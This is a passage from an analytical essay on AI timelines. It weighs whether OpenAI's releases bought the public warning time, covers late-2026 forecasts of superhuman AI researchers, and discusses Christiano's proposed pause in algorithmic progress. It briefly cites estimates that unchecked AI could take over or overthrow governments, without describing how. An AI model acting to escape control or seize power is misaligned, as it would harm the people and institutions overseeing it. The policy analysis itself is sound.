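An early advance can also give people more time to prepare, even if it brings dangerous AI closer. One commenter on a LessWrong post about OpenAI's effect on timelines argued that most AI safety work before large language models had been a dead end. The commenter said researchers had expected advanced AI to behave like a conventional computer program, but language models turned out to be more like human minds. If so, useful preparation could begin only once such models existed, and OpenAI may have moved up the start of that preparation by more than it moved up AGI.

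According to a guess in the post, something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later without OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI brought it forward by five years. If progress towards AGI depends entirely on cheaper computing, AGI arrives on the same date anyway, and the world gets five more years of warning between ChatGPT and AGI. If progress depends entirely on new ideas found one after another, AGI also comes five years sooner, so the world loses five years without gaining any warning. If it depends on both, AGI might come two years sooner, with three more years of warning.

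The post leaned towards the second case, arguing that language models are so useful and impressive that they attract the effort needed to build AGI, so they probably come a fairly fixed time before it. This is a serious objection, and the investment that followed ChatGPT supports it. But methods also depend on compute, and a late starter would have had much cheaper chips, so some extra warning seems likely. The claim that earlier safety work was wasted is less convincing. Christiano's project on human feedback began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and labs still use the technique.

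Counting warning time can reverse the ranking of the three channels. ChatGPT came out about fifteen weeks ahead of plan, so Christiano's estimate that it brought AGI forward by one to four weeks implies eleven to fourteen more weeks of warning. On Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks, the result ranges from seven more weeks of warning to one week less. A secret improvement in training efficiency that brings AGI forward by the same amount gives the public no warning. Releases can therefore leave the world better prepared than secret research does, even if they speed up AI more.

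Some precautions look worse by this measure. Longer testing before release, if it doesn't slow research, leaves the date of AGI unchanged but means the public sees each advance later. A waiting period before a lab uses its own models internally, by contrast, delays AGI without hiding advances from the public.

Extra warning is useful only if people act on it. Governments reacted to ChatGPT's launch, and Britain held its AI Safety Summit within a year. But rival companies reacted faster, and the competition between them used up some of the time the launch had given policymakers.

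### The forecasts of November 2026

These arguments became more urgent when several well-known forecasters concluded that very powerful AI might be about a year away. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presented the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, which use two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

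All the forecasters now expect the first milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much, and they give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. In the project's most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. Several simple methods produced similar dates. An extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated points to late 2027, and one based on how much staff say AI helps them points to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's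 estimate, has a median of February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for these dates than it seems.

Cotra also found that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in that community still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, and quotes one sceptic who complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Naam adds that internal data from both Google and OpenAI shows agents handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply.

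The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought the two sides together later that month. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Yet they agreed that their probabilities were close enough for the world to need a serious plan either way. That seems right, since a 20% chance within about two years is high enough to treat the present as possible crunch time.

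### Christiano's call for a pause

Christiano's forecast is more extreme than most. Without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (summarised in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while labs were still developing it, and the labs would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

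Christiano (2026) gave lectures that month, which the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking only for himself. This call is compatible with his 2022 view of the overhang. He now expects the dangerous period to begin very soon, and he wants to use time now so that labs can still slow down later, when it matters most.

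If algorithmic progress paused, labs could still train larger models with existing methods. At the growth rates used earlier, a six-month pause would delay AI by about 3.4 months, because compute would keep growing. If methods had been improving 2.8 times as fast before the pause, as a doubled overall pace would require, the delay would be 4.7 months. So the faster AI improves its own methods, the more such a pause delays progress and the harder it is to make up for the delay with extra chips.

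### What short timelines change

If dangerous AI is only a year away, a lead gained recently has little time to shrink. A three-month lead that halves every year would still be worth six weeks, compared with 11 days after three years. This strengthens the case that research matters most, particularly for discoveries that rivals can't copy within months. Sceptics can still reply that one lab moves the date by only weeks, but in this scenario those weeks would come when extra time may be most valuable.

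The case for releases weakens somewhat. Money raised after a launch in late 2026 can't get a chip factory built before the end of 2027, although it can still buy existing chips or move engineers onto AI research. New releases can also give the public only a little more warning. Some people nevertheless think the public needs to see more before any slowdown. Patel quotes a remark from the debate that "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On the AI Futures Project's dates, there may be only a few more releases that could help people understand.

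If timelines are short, norms that slowly change how labs publish research have less time to work, while limits on using new models for research could affect the most important months. The overhang argument for speed also weakens, because it depends on faster progress now being offset by slower progress later, and short timelines leave little time for that slowdown. The argument is no stronger against a brief pause, since the extra chips from a six-month pause would make up for only part of the delay.

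Stein-Perlman opposed a joint slowdown in 2023 because he thought crunch time hadn't begun. If the November forecasts are right, it has now begun, and his reasoning no longer counts against one. If Erdil's median is right instead, full automation is more than a decade away. Rivals would then have years to catch up with labs that paused now, and the leading labs might have no lead left when they needed to slow down again.
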